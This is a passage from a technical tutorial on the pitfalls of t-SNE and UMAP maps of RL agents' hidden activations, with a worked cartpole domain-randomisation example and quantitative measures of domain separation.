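t-SNE also hides genuine outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller than 1. Their Theorem 9 shows that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on a t-SNE map with many points, whatever the data. This is because the formula for P gives even a very remote point at least 1/(2n) of the total affinity, which pulls it towards the others.

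In their experiments the ratio rarely passed 0.2. With 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. An agent's layer may produce extreme activations for a few states in an unfamiliar colour, and a researcher would be more likely to find those states on the PCA map or in a list of the largest distances than on the t-SNE map.

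### Unstable maps and stable noise

Repeating a map with new embedding seeds catches only some errors. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (August 2026) ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, then aligned each map with the first and measured how far the points had moved. Stability differed greatly between datasets. For one made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, even though the settings were identical.

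The result was more worrying for points drawn from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped distribution. This distribution has no clusters, yet UMAP's maps showed denser and sparser regions in almost the same places every time, and the median of 1,000 aligned maps was nearly identical to a single map. Every run used the same sample, so each could reproduce the same chance patterns in it. An analyst who changed only the seed could easily have mistaken this agreement for evidence that the regions were real.

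The study suggests two remedies. The first is to take the median position of each point over many runs, so that the result depends less on a single unusually good or bad map. The second is to change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, which is meant to reduce false structure that recurs across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure without much effect on the usual measures of map quality. Larger amounts damaged local neighbourhoods, though they often improved measures of global structure. The study used only UMAP at default settings, so its results do not show how often t-SNE has the same problem.

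### Real clusters that fail to appear

A map can also miss groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), who found real datasets whose well-defined clusters t-SNE did not show faithfully, even after reasonable tuning. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) looked for the cause in the neighbour links computed before any point moves. Their "precision" is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and their "recall" measures how well the links connect points with the same label.

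When t-SNE was run on three well-separated clusters of 50 points, each cluster broke into many small pieces at perplexity 2. At perplexities from 5 to 68, precision was perfect and each cluster held together. Precision fell to 0.92 at perplexity 80 and to 0.37 at 149, so at 149 most of the affinity was between different clusters. The same can happen with domains. With 500 points per domain, any perplexity above 499 forces each point to have some affinity with points in other domains, however far away they are.

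No single perplexity worked well for all eight classes in a real dataset of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths. The classes broke into fragments at perplexity 30, and the best overall value found was 606. One class needed about 1,331 to hold together, but that value pulled other classes towards it. Another class appeared split in one UMAP run and whole in a second run with the same settings. Its recall was high, which showed that links connected the whole class, so the split came from how UMAP placed the points.

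Matched states can also produce a false negative, in which the map hides a difference between domains. Suppose neighbouring states lie 3 apart in the layer, while the eight coloured copies of each state lie within 0.5 of each other. The copies are each other's nearest neighbours, so a map coloured by domain looks mixed. But green may still be offset from white by the same 0.5 in every state, which was enough to ruin the toy agent's policy. To reveal the offset, the researcher can subtract the average of each state's eight copies from each copy and map the results. If the colours differ only by an offset that is the same in every state, all the vectors for one colour will then coincide.

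### A checking routine

For the 4,000 vectors in the recording plan, the following routine covers most of these problems.

1. Draw a PCA map and a histogram of the distances, and list the most remote points.
2. Reduce the vectors to 50 dimensions with PCA and run t-SNE from a PCA start at perplexities 10, 40, 100 and 300.
3. Repeat each of the four maps from five random starts, each with its own embedding seed.
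4. Make ten altered copies of the data, five with 1% noise and five that leave out a random tenth of the states, and map each at all four perplexities from a PCA start.
5. Map 4,000 random vectors from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same overall mean and covariance as the activations.
6. Drop any pattern that does not persist through steps 2 to 4, or that also appears in step 5.

The perplexities need to be far apart. On data from 23,822 mouse brain cells, Kobak and Berens got similar maps at perplexities of 20, 50 and 80, while 238 pulled related groups together but lost some fine detail. They suggest 1% of the sample size as a large perplexity, which here would be 40. The routine makes 64 maps of the activations, but computing time is no reason to skip it, since a default run on the mouse data took about 30 seconds with a fast t-SNE program.

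A PCA start makes t-SNE reproducible, so changing only the seed would produce the same map again. Random starts show which groupings persist across seeds, but they also move the groups around the map, so researchers should compare which points lie together and ignore where each group sits. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, found that layouts from random starts differed by roughly 17–27% between seeds in a variant of t-SNE that works on graphs. They therefore kept the starting positions fixed when studying the effect of a setting. The same precaution suits comparisons of perplexity, which changes the affinities before any point moves.

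In step 4, the researcher should leave out all eight coloured copies of a state together, so that the remaining states still match. The noise can be 1% of each unit's standard deviation. Instead of judging 64 maps by eye, the researcher can find each point's 15 nearest neighbours on its map and calculate the percentage that share its domain. If eight equal-sized domains are randomly mixed, this will be about 12.5%.

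The strict rule in step 6 will sometimes reject a real effect. The white and green islands in the earlier example separate at perplexity 30 and may merge at 100, although the layer contains the offset of 2 in both cases. The routine also cannot detect the additive shift. Theorem 3 holds at every perplexity, so an exaggerated gap would appear with every seed and setting. The size of a separation therefore has to be measured on the original vectors.

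Wang, Baker and colleagues applied much of this routine to their language model. Because too few neighbours can produce misleading clusters, they varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, which they reached by keeping one point in eight and setting the number to 1,000. They dismissed any pattern that did not appear in all the maps. They also varied min_dist from 0 to 0.5 and saw no substantial differences.

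They then checked one of the main changes on the map against the original 16 numbers. During training, the map had grown thicker as text fragments with repeated word sequences moved away from the rest. Over the same period, the share of those fragments' variance along the second PCA direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4% in the original data, so the thickening was not just a product of UMAP.

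## Worked example: cartpole agents and background colour

Slaoui and colleagues compared three kinds of cartpole agent to find out why randomised training left scores uneven across background colours. Another version of the paper, *Robust Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019), has the same cartpole results and adds an experiment with varied physics.

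### Three agents and one extra loss term

A background colour is a triple (r, g, b) of red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, so the possible colours fill a unit cube. The researchers used two training ranges. In the small range, all three values are at least 0.5, which covers one eighth of the cube. In the large range, only green has to be at least 0.5, which covers half the cube. Both ranges include white (1, 1, 1) and exclude black (0, 0, 0).

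The normal agent trained only on white. The randomised agent trained on colours from one of the ranges. The regularised agent also acted only on white, but its training loss had an extra term, which the researchers motivated with a bound on how much returns can differ between domains:

L = L_RL + λ · E ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²

L_RL is the ordinary DQN loss. The vector f(s) holds the last hidden layer's activations for an image s with a white background, and φ(s) is the same image with a different background from the range. E is the average over colours and the states the agent visits. λ sets the weight of the term, which is the average squared distance between activations for matched states. Minimising it brings the activations for each coloured copy closer to those for its white original.

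The program samples one background colour at the start of each episode. The agent chooses its pushes from images with a white background. After each push, the simulator renders the new state once in white and once in the sampled colour, and the program stores both images. Each update uses the white images to correct the value estimates, and the pairs of white and coloured images to shrink the distance. The coloured images therefore affect the hidden layers, although the agent never uses them to choose a push.

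All three agents had the same hyperparameters and number of training steps, but the regularised agent received more information because it had two images of each state. Slaoui and colleagues describe it as trained on one variation of the environment, which is true of its actions and rewards but not of its images.

In principle, even the randomised agent should learn to disregard the background. A DQN estimates the best return achievable after each push, and the background colour doesn't affect that return. Slaoui and colleagues give two reasons why the agent's behaviour could still depend on colour. The agent could break ties between equally good pushes differently on different backgrounds, or the network's estimates could contain errors that vary with the background. They attribute the differences in cartpole to these estimation errors.

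### Scores inside and outside the training colours

The training curves average 10 seeds per agent. The normal and regularised agents learned at about the same speed with either range, which was inevitable for the normal agent because it trained on white both times. The randomised agent learned more slowly on the small range and also performed worse on the large one.

Amiranashvili, Argus and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training of Deep RL Agents for Improved Learning under Domain Randomization*, warn that visual randomisation can slow training drastically and, on difficult tasks, prevent learning altogether. The randomised agent in Slaoui and colleagues' car-racing experiment did fail to learn. Zhao and Hospedales (2021), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, attribute poor policies to noisy gradients, which can arise when training simply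 pools experience from many randomised domains. Noisy updates could make an agent's scores uneven even if it never developed a separate routine for any colour.

Slow learning also makes the maps harder to interpret. After equal numbers of steps, the randomised agent may be at an earlier stage of learning, and its separation by colour might shrink with more training. Comparing the agents at equal scores would help distinguish slow learning from a lasting difference in encoding.

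Slaoui and colleagues compared scores across a square slice of the large colour range, fixing green at 1 and varying red and blue. The regularised agent scored consistently high across the slice, although it had acted only on white backgrounds during training. The randomised agent had trained on all of these colours, but its scores varied strongly from colour to colour. The researchers took this variation as a sign that the randomised agent had learned different policies for different domains.

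The plot shows a single training seed for each agent, and each score averages 1,000 steps, or five full-length episodes. Chance alone could make such scores vary considerably. Suppose an agent ignores colour, but one episode in eight starts from a hopeless position and ends after 10 steps, while the rest last 200. Its true average is about 176, but five-episode averages would typically differ from that by about 28 points. However, the regularised agent's scores came from the same noisy task and stayed high, so chance probably isn't the main reason these two agents differ.

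Background colour does not affect the physics, so a real difference in average score between two colours means that the agent pushes differently in at least some states. The agent could have a separate routine for each colour, but a single routine with a small colour-dependent error, like the toy layer's offset, would also give uneven scores.

In a separate test, the researchers took agents trained on the large range and scored them on greys from white to black in steps of 0.1, with 10 training seeds. Greys below 0.5 were outside the training range. The regularised agent did consistently better than the randomised one within the range, but neither extrapolated well beyond it. Slaoui and colleagues point out that the extra loss term covers only the training range, so it guarantees nothing outside it. If the simulator draws the cart in a dark colour, a black background would also hide part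 of the picture, so the failure may not be entirely due to how the network encodes colour.

They recommend making the range of colours as large as possible, so that it is more likely to include those the agent will eventually encounter. This advice has a drawback for ordinary randomisation, because the randomised agent had done worse on the larger range.

### Four maps from two recording designs

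All the maps use t-SNE on the last hidden layer, and in each one the randomised agent's activations separate by domain while the regularised agent's activations largely mix. The recordings behind them differ:

| Map | Training settings | Recorded states | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink and green | Large range | A run on white, with each state rendered again in another colour | Matched states |
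| Dark and light | Red, green and blue all at most 0.2, or all at least 0.8 | One episode on white, with each state rendered again in other colours | Matched states |
| Black to white | Same as for dark and light | An episode on each of several greys | Separate runs |
| Two physics settings | Pole length 0.5 with gravity 9.8, and pole length 1 with gravity 50 | 10,000 steps of play, with a 20% chance of a random push | Separate runs |

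The pink-and-green map is the best evidence that the randomised agent's last hidden layer encodes background colour. Because the states are matched, only the background can explain the split. Both colours are in the training range, so unfamiliarity can't explain it. But the states all come from episodes with a white background, so the map may contain few of the situations in which the agent fails on green.

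For the dark-and-light map, the researchers trained new agents on two opposite corners of the colour cube. Each corner fills only 0.8% of the cube, and the agents saw no colours in between. The randomised agent's map again showed two groups. But the images already fall into two groups, so a network could produce this map just by passing on some of the brightness. Raw pixels and an untrained network would be useful controls. The states also come from one episode of at most 200 steps, so many are near-duplicates, which can exaggerate a small gap on a t-SNE map.

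These agents had trained on backgrounds close to black. The agents that failed on dark greys in the extrapolation test were different ones, which had trained on the large range and had never seen such backgrounds. Together, the two results therefore do not show that an agent with separate dark and light clusters fails on dark backgrounds.

The black-to-white map covers the dark-and-light agents again and adds the greys between 0.2 and 0.8, which the agents had not seen in training. Slaoui and colleagues conclude from it that the regularised agent is more robust to changes of domain. The map is much weaker evidence than the first two, because each grey has its own episode, and the randomised agent may have reached different states on a mid-grey background than on white.

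### The map with different physics

In the physics experiment, Slaoui and colleagues replaced the images with six numbers: the usual four cartpole numbers, the length of the pole and the strength of gravity. The agents' input therefore identified the domain directly. The two gravity values differ by 40.2, far more than the pole's angle in radians can vary while the agent is balancing it. Unless the program rescales the inputs, even an untrained network's activations would probably separate by domain. Gravity also changes which states the agent reaches, and the recording used separate runs.

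The researchers describe the randomised agent's representations as completely different in the two settings, and they attribute its unstable training to this difference. The map shows one training seed, but they report that its general appearance is repeatable.

The agents' scores are better evidence of specialisation. The researchers tested the agents on pole lengths and gravities absent from training, using five training seeds and four episodes per seed. The randomised agent scored well in two distinct regions, one for each training setting, while the regularised agent's scores were more even. The two settings have different sets of optimal policies. Slaoui and colleagues argue that the regulariser restricts the agent to policies that do not depend on the physics, and that these are more likely to work in new settings. Some of the randomised agent's specialisation may have been useful in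 the settings where it trained, unlike the response to a background colour.

### The spread of estimated values

For the colour experiment, Slaoui and colleagues also calculated a measure that doesn't depend on t-SNE. They took states from a run on white, rendered them in different colours from the large range, and measured the standard deviation of each agent's value estimates across colours. They then averaged these standard deviations over the states and 10 training seeds.

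| Agent | Standard deviation of estimated value across colours |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10.1 |
| Randomised | 6.2 |
| Regularised | 3.7 |

The randomised agent's value estimates thus varied about 39% less with colour than the normal agent's, and the regularised agent's varied 40% less than the randomised agent's. This suggests that randomisation made the agent less sensitive to colour, though not as much as regularisation did. From the maps alone, a reader might instead conclude that randomisation had taught the agent to treat colours separately.

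The two results are compatible, because a gap on a t-SNE map is weak evidence of how large the gap is in the layer's activations. A map of the normal agent would have helped as a comparison, but Slaoui and colleagues discuss maps only for the other two agents.

The 39% figure may be misleading because the spread is in units of estimated return, so it also depends on the general size of the estimates. If the normal agent's estimates averaged 80 and the randomised agent's averaged 40, perhaps because the second agent plays worse, spreads of 10.1 and 6.2 would be about 13% and 16% of the average. The randomised agent would then be slightly more sensitive to colour in relative terms. Reporting the average estimates alongside the spreads would show whether this is the case.

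Some of the normal agent's spread may also be an erratic response to colours it had never seen. An untrained network could not replace this agent as a baseline because its estimates have no meaningful scale. An agent trained on a few colours could help to show how quickly the spread falls as the variety of training colours increases.

### From a split map to a different policy

Slaoui and colleagues write that the randomised agent is "likely to learn a different policy" for a different background colour. They infer this from the pink-and-green map, without comparing the agent's pushes on the mapped states. They also call that map "representative" without saying how many agents they examined.

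As in the toy layer, the colours could separate in the hidden layer without changing any push. If the estimated returns on pink are 60 for left and 61 for right, and green adds 6 to both, the estimated value rises by 6 but the agent still pushes right. If green adds 6 to the left estimate and only 4 to the right one, the estimates become 66 and 65 and the agent pushes left. Neither a map of the layer nor the spread of values can distinguish these cases.

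The uneven scores on the colour slice make the second possibility plausible for some states, but it is unclear whether those are the states that separate on the map. The researchers could have checked how often the preferred push changed with the background, since they had the network's estimates for matched states on both colours. Even frequent changes would not show that the agent had learned a separate strategy for each colour, because errors near the boundary between left and right could also change the preferred push.

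### How much the loss term explains the merged map

The regularised agent's merged map mainly shows that the optimisation worked, not that the method teaches an agent to ignore colour. The extra loss term penalises distances between coloured copies in the last hidden layer, and the map shows those same distances. If training reduces the penalty to zero, the copies coincide exactly and the map has to merge.

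The merged t-SNE map confirms a little more than a low penalty would. A network can lower the penalty without removing colour information by multiplying its last-layer activations by 0.1 and its output weights by 10. This leaves the value estimates unchanged and cuts the penalty to a hundredth of its size, but it also preserves the relative distances between activations, so t-SNE would produce the same map. The merged map is therefore evidence that rescaling alone did not lower the penalty.

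The objection also applies in part to the regularised agent's low value spread. Each value estimate is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations plus a constant, so the estimates for two colours can differ by at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between their activations. Pulling the activations together therefore limits the spread, unless the weights grow to compensate. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between 10.1 and 6.2, because neither the normal nor the randomised agent had the extra term.

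The regulariser can still be useful. If two colours produce the same last-layer activations, the agent must act identically on both, and the loss term does not guarantee the consistently high scores, so they are evidence of success. The circularity matters when the merged map is the standard for judging the randomised agent, because an agent trained with no penalty on the distances will tend to look separated next to one trained to minimise them.

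*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021) has a similar pattern. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, each with four backgrounds, and tested them on two new backgrounds. In their method, a classifier learns to identify the background from the network's features. A reversed gradient then changes the features to make the classifier less accurate, which discourages the network from keeping information about the background. The strength of the reversal rises from 0 to almost 1 over the first million steps, which limits the effect of the classifier's early mistakes.

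To make the maps, Li and colleagues recorded one episode of 500 observations per background and ran t-SNE on the 50 features. The features separated by background in a standard agent and mixed in their own agent. The standard agent had trained on the same four backgrounds, so its split is broadly in line with the randomised cartpole agent's. It is not a replication, because the tasks and the learning algorithm were different. Each background was also recorded in a separate run, so the states visited may again have differed between backgrounds.

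Li and colleagues take the maps as confirmation that their method can remove features the policy doesn't need. For the four training backgrounds, the result again follows partly from the loss. The two new backgrounds are a fairer test, since the classifier never saw them. Li and colleagues' agents also scored higher than the baselines on the new backgrounds in all four tasks, averaged over three training seeds, and those scores do not depend on a map.

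A fairer cartpole test would likewise exclude some colours from the penalty, for example all backgrounds with red between 0.4 and 0.6, and then map matched states in those colours only. The black-to-white map is close to this test, because the penalty did not cover the middle greys. The mixing in those greys is more informative than the mixing of pink and green, but because the episodes are separate, it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the encoding of colour.

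## Measuring domain separation in the full activation space

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map can exaggerate a gap to almost any degree, so researchers have to measure the size of a separation on the activation vectors themselves. The table lists four measures. In the formulas, h(s, d) is the activation vector for state s in domain d, ‖·‖ is straight-line distance, and K is the number of domains. Each domain contributes the same number of vectors.

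| Measure | Formula | Value when the domains mix fully |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette by domain | (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over vectors | about 0 |
| Matched-distance ratio | average ‖h(s, d) − h(s, d′)‖ ÷ average ‖h(s, d) − h(s′, d)‖ | 0 if every state has the same vector in every domain |
| Domain classifier | correct domain labels ÷ held-out vectors | about 1/K |
| Entanglement score | soft nearest neighbour loss with domains as classes | about ln K |

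### Silhouette and matched distances

In the silhouette formula, a is a vector's average distance to the other vectors in its own domain, and b is its average distance to the vectors in the nearest other domain. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when domains overlap.

The silhouette can mislead when there are more than two domains, because it compares each point only with the nearest other domain. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) examines this problem in cell biology, where researchers combine cells measured in several batches and want the batches to mix. Batches correspond to domains, and cell types correspond roughly to states. Many studies treat a silhouette near 0 as proof of good mixing, but a batch can reach 0 by overlapping with only one other batch.

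Suppose eight background colours form four pairs. The two colours in a pair overlap completely, with an average distance of 2 both within and between them, and the other pairs are 20 away. The silhouette is 0 for every colour, although the layer contains four separate groups. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found the same fault in real data from bone-marrow samples collected at two sites, where a silhouette-based score favoured results with stronger batch effects over better-mixed ones. Their correction computes b as the average distance to the vectors of all other domains. In the colour example, b becomes (2 + 6 × 20) / 7 ≈ 17.4 and the silhouette rises to 0.89. They also recommend replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors. In their tests, cosine distance separated good results from bad ones more clearly.

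The silhouette also works badly for long, thin groups. Suppose tilt spreads the white vectors evenly along a line of length 60, and the green vectors form a parallel line 2 away. The average silhouette is only about 0.01, even though a flat boundary between the lines separates the colours perfectly. If the states are matched across domains, a researcher can subtract each state's average over the domains before computing the silhouette. All the white vectors then fall on one point and all the green vectors on another, so the silhouette is 1. It makes sense to report both scores, because the first depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the states, while the subtraction removes that spread from the second.

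The matched-distance ratio makes the same comparison more directly. It divides the average distance between copies of one state in different domains by the average distance between different states in the same domain. For the two parallel lines it is 2/20 = 0.1, so changing the colour moves the activations a tenth as far, on average, as changing the state. The numerator uses the recording plan's 14,000 matched pairs, and the denominator uses 998,000 pairs of different states.

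The ratio also detects some changes that the silhouette misses. If the green background reverses the sign of the tilt, and tilts are spread evenly between −10° and 10°, the white and green vectors cover the same line and the silhouette is about 0. But the copies of a state are 10 apart on average and different states 6.7 apart, so the ratio is 1.5.

The ratio depends strongly on which states are sampled. If a researcher records only the first few steps of each episode, the average distance between states might fall from 20 to 4. The ratio would then rise from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the agent has not changed, so comparisons between agents need to use the same states.

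### The entanglement score and its temperature

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured how thoroughly classes mix inside a network. One of their uses was close to a domain comparison. They labelled images as real or generated and tracked how the two groups mixed as an image generator improved. With domains as classes, their loss is the entanglement score:

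L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) ÷ Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T) ]

Here j runs over the other vectors in the domain of i, and k runs over all vectors except i. The fraction is the probability of picking a neighbour from the same domain as i when closer vectors are more likely to be picked. The temperature T controls how fast the chance of picking a vector falls with its distance from i.

A simple example at T = 1 has four points on a line, with one domain at 0 and 1 and the other at 3 and 4. For the point at 1, the other point in its domain has weight e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, while the points at 3 and 4 together have weight e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.018. The point at 1 therefore adds ln(1 + 0.018/0.368) ≈ 0.05. The point at 0 is further from the other domain and adds almost nothing. By symmetry, the points at 3 and 4 add the same amounts, so the score, which is the average over all four points, is about 0.02.

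Suppose instead that one domain has points at 0 and 2 and the other has points at 1 and 3. For the point at 0, the other point in its domain has weight 0.018 and the other domain has weight 0.368, so the point at 0 adds about 3.0. The point at 1 has neighbours from the other domain on both sides, so it adds about 3.7. The score is about 3.4.

If many points from K equal-sized domains mix at random, about 1/K of the weight around each point belongs to its own domain, so the score is about ln K, or 0.69 for two domains and 2.08 for eight. The alternating points score 3.4, much higher than 0.69, because each point's nearest neighbour always belongs to the other domain, unlike in a random mix.

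Matched states can also push the score far above 2.08 when the temperature is low. If the eight coloured copies of a state lie close together, each copy's nearest neighbours all have labels different from its own. To avoid this, a researcher can keep one randomly chosen colour per state, compute the score on the remaining 500 vectors, and average the scores over many such choices.

Frosst and colleagues explain that at a low temperature, small distances dominate and the exact distances between remote points hardly matter. Raising T gives remote points more influence. At T = 100, the separated arrangement on the line scores 1.04 and the alternating one 1.11. As T increases further, both scores approach ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because for each point, the other three approach equal weight and one of them is in the same domain.

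Dividing all activations by 10 has the same effect as raising T from 1 to 100. Two agents with identical arrangements can therefore get very different scores at T = 1 because one has larger activations. Frosst and colleagues remove this dependence by taking the lowest score over all temperatures, which they find by gradient descent on T. Since the score approaches about ln K at very high temperatures, the lowest score cannot be much above ln K, even with matched copies. However, taking the lowest score always selects the temperature at which the domains appear most separate, so the selected T is worth reporting too.

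Frosst and colleagues point out that the loss is also low when a class forms several distant clusters, as long as each cluster contains only that class, so a low score does not mean that each domain occupies a single region. Groups of near-duplicate frames, each from one domain, would form such clusters.

They also expect the score to agree with t-SNE, since both rely on similar calculations. A low score on the full vectors is therefore only partly independent confirmation of a split map. A score computed from map coordinates, as Dai and colleagues did for their robot arms, also reflects the map's distortions.

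### Domain classifiers in a wide layer

A domain classifier predicts the domain from the activation vector. Logistic regression is a simple choice. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each domain and picks the domain with the highest sum. The researcher trains it on some of the states and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the domains are eight equally common colours, random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time.

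All eight copies of a state must be in the same part of the train/test split, and keeping whole episodes together is safer still. If the copies are separated, then in a layer that mixes the colours well, the nearest training vectors to a test vector may be the same state in the other seven colours. A classifier that copies its neighbours' labels would then do worse than guessing, and a reader might mistake its low accuracy for strong evidence of mixing.

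Accuracy is a poor measure of the size of a separation. If one unit is always 0 on white and 0.5 on green, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy, the same as if the unit were 500 on green. High accuracy also doesn't establish whether the agent uses the information, which requires a test of its behaviour.

Wide layers also make overfitting easy. A linear classifier with 512 inputs and a constant can separate any two-way labelling of up to 513 points if the points are affinely independent. With 250 states in two colours, there are 500 vectors, so the classifier could reach perfect training accuracy even with random labels. Memorising is much less likely to produce high held-out accuracy, but a classifier can still exploit anything else that the training and test vectors share.

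Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how much a classifier achieves by itself. They trained the same kind of classifier on the same inputs with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on identifying parts of speech, linear classifiers were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to start with a linear one here.

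For matched states, the shuffled-label control is enough if the researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the split and any tuning, for each shuffle. Held-out accuracy should then be close to 12.5%. If it is clearly higher over many shuffles, information is leaking between the training and test vectors.

Separate runs need a stricter control, because a classifier can predict the colour from the time step if the agent fails sooner on green. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar shortcut in language models. Its classifiers predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into the model will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a classifier could predict success from a state's position.

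One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which a classifier can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps only the difference between early and late positions. Classifiers trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an agent study, a researcher could likewise shuffle colours among vectors from the same time step and test the classifier on whole unseen episodes.

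However, a high control score can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a control task that assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word. The method under test scored 74.48% on this task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. Under the usual interpretation, that small gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the study's other results. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a classifier learn random labels. If a layer encodes which word it received, a classifier can learn any fixed label for that word. Likewise, even a simple classifier may easily learn a random label for each episode because the layer encodes details of the episode. The untrained-network control is therefore worth running for classifiers as well.

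### Information about levels in actors and critics

Mutual information measures how much information about the domain the activations contain, without training a classifier. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) estimated it for agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They write it as I(Z; L), where Z is the activations and L is the identity of the training level. It is 0 if the activations contain no information about the level. They used 200 levels for each game, so it can reach ln 200 ≈ 5.3 if the levels are equally common.

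Garcin and colleagues studied agents that have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The two can share hidden layers or have separate ones. The researchers suspected that separate layers help because the actor and critic need different information, and they compared the two designs after training.

They took 4,096 time steps from each agent's play and used a nearest-neighbour estimator by Kraskov and colleagues, which Ross extended to labelled data. Roughly, the estimator finds the distance from each vector to its third-nearest neighbour in the same level, then counts the vectors from all levels within that distance. The fewer of these vectors that come from other levels, the higher the estimate. Other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures gave broadly similar results.

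Garcin and colleagues also divided I(Z; L) by the information that the agent's observations contain about the level, which gives the share of that information the layer keeps. The table shows this share for three training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Shared layers | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% | 81.7% |

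For PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, separation reduced level information in the actor by 20% relative to the shared layers and increased it in the critic by 35%. PPG and DCPG also train the actor's layers to predict future reward, and their actors had about as much level information as the shared layers or slightly more. Garcin and colleagues argue that learning to predict reward can bring level information into the actor because future reward depends on the level, for example on how much of it remains.

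Domain separation found in a shared layer or a critic may therefore help with value estimation but have little to do with choosing actions. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional observations, which makes the estimated share kept by the layer too high. Garcin and colleagues cap this share at 100%.

Procgen levels differ in layout and starting positions as well as appearance, so the figures do not apply directly to background colours. The agents also visit different states in each level, which alone can produce level information in the activations unless states are matched across levels. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this effect with an assembly line where the agent accepts or rejects parts. An ideal actor needs only two activation vectors, one for "accept" and one for "reject". If 30% of parts are defective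 in one level and 50% in another, observing the "reject" vector makes the second level more likely, even though both levels use the same two vectors.

Garcin and colleagues also connect level information to performance on new levels. If returns always lie between −D/2 and D/2, the average return on the training levels exceeds the average on the full range of levels by at most √(2D² · I(Z; L) / N). Here Z comes from the actor and N is the number of training levels. With N = 200 and the maximum information of 5.3, the limit is 0.23D. Halving the information lowers the limit to 0.16D.

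This is only an upper limit, so an actor with a lot of level information may still do well on new levels. Augmenting the actor's training images improved scores on both training and new levels for all three algorithms, but the share kept by the PPO actor barely changed, from 52.3% to 54.3%. Reducing level information is evidently not the only way to improve generalisation.

### Splitting the variance into state, domain and interaction

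High separation by any of these measures could come from a domain offset or from a change in how the layer encodes the state. With matched states, a researcher can distinguish the two by splitting each activation vector into four parts:

h(s, d) = m + A(s) + B(d) + C(s, d)

The vector m is the average of all activation vectors. A(s) is the average for state s over all domains, minus m. B(d) is the average for domain d over all states, minus m. The interaction, C(s, d), is what remains of the activation vector after subtracting m, A(s) and B(d). When every state appears once in every domain, the average squared lengths of A, B and C add up to the total variance. A pure domain offset affects only B, while an effect of colour that differs from state to state appears in C.

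Two states on white and black backgrounds show why the split matters:

| State | White | Black with an offset | Black with a reversed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 6) | (2, 6) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 6) | (0, 6) |

In both cases the average of all four vectors is (1, 3), and each vector is at squared distance 1² + 3² = 10 from it. The domain averages, (1, 0) and (1, 6), are each at squared distance 9 from the overall average, so the domain accounts for 90% of the variance.

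The two cases differ in the other 10%. With the offset, the state averages are (0, 3) and (2, 3), each at squared distance 1 from the centre, so the state accounts for all of it. With the reversed code, both state averages are (1, 3), so the interaction accounts for it instead and the state accounts for nothing.

A map coloured by domain shows the same two clusters either way. In both cases, the silhouette is 0.68 and the entanglement score at T = 1 is practically 0. Even the matched-distance ratio hardly changes, from 3.0 to 3.2.

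The large domain share can easily make the interaction hard to see, so it helps to leave out the domain part and compute interaction ÷ (state + interaction). This share is 0% for the offset and 100% for the reversed code. If black only makes the response to tilt 20% stronger, it is just under 1%. If the colours have equally strong but completely unrelated encodings, it is 87.5% for eight colours and 50% for two, because averaging so few encodings leaves some state variance. Computing the share for each pair of colours can show which colours cause a high overall value.

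A substantial interaction is evidence of a domain-specific representation, but it may not affect the agent's behaviour. The toy layer that encodes tilt in its first unit on white and in its second on green has an interaction share of 50%, yet its output layer gives both units the same weight, so the output responds to tilt in the same way in both domains. The shares should therefore accompany a test of what fixed weights can extract from the activations in each domain.

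### Why CKA misses a reversed code

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations for the same inputs, and it may seem ideal for matched states. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing layers and networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used measures for that purpose.

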